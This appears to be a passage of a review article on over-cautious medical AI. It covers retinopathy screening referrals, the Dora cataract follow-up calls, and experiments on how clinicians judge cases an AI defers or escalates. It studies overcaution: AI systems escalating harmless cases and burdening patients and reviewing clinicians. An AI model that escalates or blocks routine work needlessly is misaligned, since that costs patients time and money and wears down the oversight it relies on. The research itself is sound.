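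But many of these referrals are useful. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites evidence that half of patients with ungradable images have a significant eye problem. Cataracts, for example, can both blur a photograph and need treatment. If the same share applied in the 10 centres, about 200 of the 400 referrals would reveal a significant eye problem. About 50% would be unnecessary, a much lower share than if one counts only retinopathy.

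Human readers also disagree about which images are good enough to grade. In the same study, they called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable, and a retina specialist rejected fewer than an optometrist or a general ophthalmologist. The software's rates in Thailand and at the 10 centres both fall within that range. A clinic could avoid some referrals by improving the lighting or retaking the photograph while the patient is still there. The software would not have to accept worse images, so this should not increase the number of missed cases.

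### Automated calls after cataract surgery

*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes how England's NHS uses Dora, an automated telephone system that calls patients after cataract surgery and can pass them to a clinician. Three to four weeks after the operation, Dora asks about redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters. Fixed rules then produce a pass or a fail, and a clinician reviews the result.

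In a multicentre study that *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* cites, Dora identified 94% of patients who needed further management and correctly cleared 86% of those who did not, so its false escalation rate was 14%. If one patient in ten needed further management, a clinic with 1,000 patients would get 94 needed escalations and 126 unnecessary ones. About 57% of the escalations would be unnecessary, but clinicians would have to contact only 220 patients, compared with all 1,000 without Dora.

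A Dutch version escalated more often. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* reports that the system found no clinical concerns in 41.4% of patients (36 people) one week after surgery, so these patients could have avoided a call from a clinician, while the rest might still have needed one. The earlier timing may explain part of the difference, because a recovering eye is more likely to be red or sore after one week than after four.

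Whether this saves work depends on what the clinic did before. If it used to call every patient, Dora removes four calls in ten. But some clinics don't arrange early follow-up after uncomplicated operations, since research suggests it can safely wait two to four weeks. In those clinics, a call after one week would create work for the staff.

### Which patients bear the burden

An unnecessary trip to a specialist is a greater burden for someone who lives far away, loses a day's pay or needs help to travel. Where hospitals have little room for referrals, as in the Nigerian example, it may also take an appointment from another patient. But there is almost no evidence on whether over-cautious AI affects some groups more than others. None of the four studies in Alamoudi and colleagues' review compared triage accuracy by any social characteristic, reported patients' education or disability status,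 or measured their comfort with digital tools.

The people most likely to struggle with these tools are also often missing from the studies. The Marburg study included only German speakers. The Swiss study excluded anyone who couldn't use a tablet or communicate in German, French, Italian or English. The Brazilian app belongs to a private hospital whose patients usually pay for their own care or have particular insurance. Elsewhere, according to *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker*, people who use digital health services tend to be younger, better educated and better off. Error rates from these groups may not apply to an older patient who describes her symptoms in a second language.

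A patient who doesn't understand a question because of a language barrier might answer "yes" to be safe and get an unnecessary referral, or answer "no" and have a real problem missed. Dora's current NHS calls are in English. Its developers plan a trial in several languages, with a language model handling the conversation and the same fixed rules deciding who passes. If the researchers report unnecessary and missed escalations for each language, they could test whether either is more common among patients who don't speak English.

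The researchers could have made some of these comparisons with the data they already had. Three of the four primary-care studies recorded age and sex, and the American one also recorded race and type of insurance. Some of the studies had so few patients that only large differences would show up.

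## Experiments on clinicians who receive the escalated cases

Escalation protects a patient only if the clinician who receives the case judges it well. Most of the theory and the retrospective tests assume that clinicians decide as they would have without an AI. In one experiment, clinicians who saw a message that an AI had deferred to them missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Other experiments suggest that people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, as they may be among the cases an over-cautious system escalates. None of the experiments described here tested clinicians on a long run of unnecessary escalations, so the effect of over-caution on their judgment is still partly inferred.

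### "The model defers to you"

For *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states. About seven in ten were senior hospital physicians, and most of the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each clinician read nine cases drawn from 45 real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three, or none. The clinicians rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100 and then chose treatments.

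Clinicians had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly gave each clinician one of two versions of an AI tool. One version showed a score for every condition. The other hid the scores on which the model was usually wrong and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers picked the hidden scores by hand. They made up 28 of the model's 135 predictions and had an average accuracy of 10%. Before using this version, clinicians had to confirm that they understood a deferral to mean no opinion either way.

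The results for those 28 predictions were:

| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments chosen | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(An appendix puts the three figures for correct diagnoses two or three points lower, with the same pattern.)

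Hiding the wrong predictions prevented most of the damage to diagnostic accuracy, but clinicians then missed more treatments than they had without AI, a statistically significant rise. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%. The abstract reports this as an 18% increase without mentioning that it was not statistically significant. Tang and Chen cite the study as showing that deferral "relocates error rather than removing it". That is fair for diagnosis when deferral is compared with no AI, but too harsh when it is compared with showing clinicians the wrong predictions, because deferral removed some of the errors those predictions caused.

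Jabbour and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a hint that the condition was absent, despite the check on their understanding. They may have focused on the conditions that still had a score because those came to mind more easily. Or the deferral message may have made the case seem harder, which could have led them to reason more slowly and analytically, a style some research links to more diagnostic errors. They did rate these cases as slightly harder than cases without AI (1.27 versus 1.17 on a four-point scale).

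The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters for a service like Doctronic's. If visible scores for other conditions caused the problem, it should disappear when the AI hands over a whole case without scores. But if clinicians read a deferral as reassurance, the problem could affect any escalation.

Another possible cause is that the cases without AI always came first, so clinicians may have been tired or hasty by the time they reached the others. Missed treatments were about equally common in the two AI groups, which fits this explanation. On the predictions that the model mostly got right, misses did not rise in the later cases, but good advice could have offset any tiredness.

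The AI in this study was also far from over-cautious, since it would have been wrong on about nine in ten of the predictions it withheld. Each clinician saw only three cases with a deferral, so they had no chance to learn to expect most escalations to be harmless.

### When real problems are rare

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that found this in laboratories, in simulated baggage screening by trained staff, and in real mammography. Misses rose when 10% or fewer of the items contained a target, and people also decided faster that nothing was there.

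*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which university students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in advance and got no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those cells. As the proportion rose, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

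Adding reviewers did not solve the problem. Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students and found slightly more misses at 10% than with a single student. If each reviewer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.49, it is about 0.485. A service that acted on any one reviewer's concern would catch more problems, but it would also get more false alarms.

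Escalated cases sometimes include more real problems than this. Physicians in Utah agreed with 69% of the escalations they received. Deferral can also concentrate rare conditions in the cases clinicians receive. When Pesenti and colleagues set three deferral methods to pass on about 10% of chest X-rays, the methods passed on 38% to 48% of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. If the test images had the same proportion, about one deferred image in seven or eight would have shown one.

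The risk that clinicians miss a problem grows as the escalation threshold falls, because a smaller share of the escalated cases need them. In the earlier set of 1,000 requests, only 12% of the cases that the cheapest policy escalated needed a clinician, close to the level at which misses rose in the experiments. Problems are even rarer among the cases that the AI handles itself, at 5 out of 860 (about 0.6%) in the first invented table. A physician who signs off hundreds of prepared renewals may therefore be more likely to overlook a problem than one who receives the escalations.

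Pesenti and colleagues' own experiment suggests a different error. They asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images that an AI had deferred as smooth or not smooth. People whose images came mostly from one class became less accurate on that class. The researchers think participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers after giving the same one many times in a row. If clinicians react the same way, many harmless escalations could lead them to order unnecessary tests rather than miss real problems. However, the explanation comes from exploratory analyses, and neither these participants nor the students were clinicians.

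In a separate test on a medical crowdsourcing platform, Epping and colleagues mixed images with known answers into the work and gave people feedback on them. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the ordinary images throughout. People missed fewer of them when the share in the feedback images was raised from 20% to 50%, and when they were asked for a probability instead of a yes or no. A medical service could mix in old cases in the same way, although reviewers would spend time on patients who no longer needed them.

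Attention can fade very quickly after a visible mistake. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people overseeing an AI agent on non-medical tasks, some of which had hidden defects. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These 35 tasks are only suggestive evidence, but they fit the idea that reviewers relax after seeing the AI get something right. Many participants also remained confident after missing a defect.

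### Less time for each case

Unnecessary escalations could also weaken review by leaving less time for each case. The queue model assumed that a clinician spends an average of six minutes per case and lets the queue grow. If 12 cases arrive each hour, she has to either let patients wait longer and longer or cut her average to less than five minutes.

The evidence here that hurrying causes misses is weaker than the evidence on rare targets. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who spotted a defect tended to spend longer on the task, but finding a defect may slow people down. The clinicians who graded Sentinel's home readings worked quickly and may have missed dangers as a result. Neither study varied the time available. A direct test would give similar clinicians the same cases with different time limits and count missed problems as well as unnecessary referrals.

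### What an overridden alert shows

Hospitals faced a similar problem before AI. Doctors override many of the alerts from prescribing software, but the override rate alone doesn't show whether the alerts were wrong or the doctors were careless. People still often take a high rate as proof of alert fatigue, in which doctors get so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them.

Suppose a surgical ward and a heart ward each get 100 alerts. In the surgical ward, 10 alerts call for a different prescription, and the doctors act on those 10 and override the other 90. In the heart ward, 40 alerts call for a change, but the doctors act on only 30 of them and override the other 70 alerts. The surgical ward has the higher override rate, even though its doctors made no mistakes and the heart ward's doctors overrode 10 alerts that called for a change.

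A doctor can also have good reason to override a correct alert. For example, the doctor may know that two drugs together can raise a patient's potassium, but prescribe both because the patient needs them and order a blood test to check the level.

Researchers can judge overrides by writing criteria for each type of alert and having pharmacists or doctors check a sample of charts against them. An override of an allergy warning might count as appropriate if the patient has since taken the drug without a reaction. In the potassium example, the reviewer would look for the blood test. Reviewers can also look for later injuries, though a careless override may not harm the patient. To show fatigue, researchers would need to find that inappropriate overrides become more common as doctors receive more alerts.

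The same caveat applies to escalations that end in an unchanged prescription. Utah's 31% figure is more informative than a count of such cases would be, because physicians judged whether each escalation was overly cautious.

### What to send with the case

An escalation message can give the clinician the reason for the escalation, the fact the AI was missing, and the AI's provisional answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, recommends including a summary of what the system has done, the reason for escalating with supporting evidence, and next steps clearly labelled as suggestions. In its example, a system that helps manage blood glucose escalates when its confidence falls below 0.7. The message includes the original recommendation, the safety concern, the confidence score and a more conservative alternative. The guide doesn't test whether this design improves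 decisions.

The provisional answer is probably the riskiest part of an escalation, because an AI should escalate the cases on which its answers are least reliable. Jabbour and colleagues' two AI groups give a rough idea of the harm. Clinicians were right 56% of the time when they saw the unreliable predictions and 64% when those predictions were withheld, although the researchers compared each group only with work without AI, not with the other group.

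*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) separately tested the effects of telling people that the AI had deferred and of showing them its prediction, using people who looked for animals in wildlife photographs. The two had distinct effects on accuracy. According to Pesenti and colleagues' summary, the prediction anchored people's judgment, pulling their answers towards the AI's. This supports disclosing the deferral and withholding the prediction, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study received such a message and still missed more treatments.

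A provisional answer may be worth including for some types of case. In the chest X-ray data that Sun and colleagues used, AI help raised radiologists' accuracy most for fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and fractures, but it did not help with every finding. They tested selective help only on existing readings, so they couldn't see how radiologists would react to getting the AI's opinion on only some cases.

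Adding reasons or sources to an AI's answer doesn't reliably protect clinicians from being misled when the answer is wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give an AI's advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It also cites evidence that experienced physicians resisted incorrect advice better than lay people did. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered 16 questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy improved, but they also relied on the AI when they should not have.

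*DiagLink* (2026), a study of a diagnostic assistant that shows its reasoning, reports no noticeable anchoring. Physicians using it put the correct diagnosis first in 9 of 12 cases, up from 7 with a baseline system, and their average time fell from 18.6 minutes to 7.8. Their trust ratings were 81 for correct diagnoses and 30 for incorrect ones. These results don't rule out anchoring, because physicians can distrust most wrong answers and still be swayed by a few, and 12 cases are too few to tell. To measure anchoring, the researchers would need to compare physicians who saw a wrong diagnosis with physicians who judged the same case without it.

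An escalation message can give the reason for escalating without suggesting a diagnosis. For the clopidogrel patient, it could read "reported a bruise; cause unknown", so the doctor would know to ask about the cause. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* also deals with missing facts, but it tested models without clinicians and had no clinically validated way to judge whether a deferral was appropriate. None of these experiments compared messages with and without the missing fact. Until one does, a cautious design would show the reason and the missing fact first, and reveal the AI's provisional answer only after the clinician has recorded her own.

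### Is a clinician in the loop a safeguard?

US, European and World Health Organization guidance recommends that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already have little time or attention to spare. The article describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI was right.

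A clinician may therefore act on an AI's over-caution even when she disagrees with it. An escalation without a diagnosis puts less pressure on her than the thyroid flag does, but she may still order a test to protect herself. An unnecessary escalation would then cause harm beyond the consultation.

Prospective review does catch errors, however. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the model was right on only 10% of the selected predictions, yet clinicians who saw them still reached the correct diagnosis 56% of the time, so they must have corrected at least about half of the model's errors. Utah's physicians also questioned 9% of the recommended renewals before any reached a pharmacy, though they may have approved other doubtful ones.

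Clinicians can also reject good advice. On the 107 predictions that the model mostly got right, its accuracy was 91%, while clinicians who saw its scores were right 86% of the time. Combining both sets according to their size gives these approximate accuracies across all 135 predictions:

| Who decides | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% |
| Clinician without AI | 77% |
| Clinician who sees every prediction | 80% |
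| Clinician who sees only the predictions the AI does not withhold | 81% |

Review was therefore useful, but clinicians still got about one diagnosis in five wrong. Deferral improved the overall result by only about a point, even though the researchers knew the right answers when they chose which predictions to defer.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* tests a stronger form of prospective review. An AI called g-AMIE, which may not give individual medical advice, interviews the patient and then drafts a note, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician can read the whole conversation, edit the drafts, and either approve the message or arrange to speak to the patient. In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, the final decisions were better after g-AMIE's interviews than after interviews by early-career physicians, or by nurse practitioners and physician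 assistants, under the same restrictions. Reviewing the AI's work also took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in an earlier study.

This is evidence that prospective review can work, but it doesn't show how many errors the reviewers caught. The final decisions may have been better mainly because the AI's drafts were better. One draft printed in the paper did not mention that the patient might need hospital admission, an omission that the study's scoring was designed to detect. The researchers also say that their set-up probably underestimates what clinicians can do, because it doesn't match how clinicians normally work.

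### What simulated cases can show

Simulations use written cases or actors playing patients, so researchers can give many clinicians the same patient with a known diagnosis and change only the AI's message. This makes simulations good for testing whether a particular message changes clinicians' decisions, and in which direction. Researchers can also include dangerous AI errors that would be unethical to test on real patients.

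These experiments are much less useful for estimating how often errors would occur in a clinic. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study typically finished the survey in about 20 minutes. They could not phone a patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and no one would be hurt if they were wrong. In a clinic, they might be more careful because they are responsible for real patients, or less careful because the waiting room is full. A short survey also would not capture habits that build up over months of unnecessary escalations.

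*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, the system g-AMIE builds on, with patients at a primary care clinic. The researchers didn't show AMIE's management plans to patients or doctors, so the study couldn't test whether doctors would notice a bad plan. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found that AI tools sometimes improve clinicians' decisions and sometimes don't, and that the reasons are often unclear.

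With its clinicians' consent, a service could add old cases with known problems to their ordinary queue and record how many of the problems they catch. If the catch rate fell after long runs of unnecessary escalations, that would be direct evidence that over-caution makes review less safe. The test cases would have to be rare enough not to change what clinicians expect to find, so a small service might need months to collect enough results.
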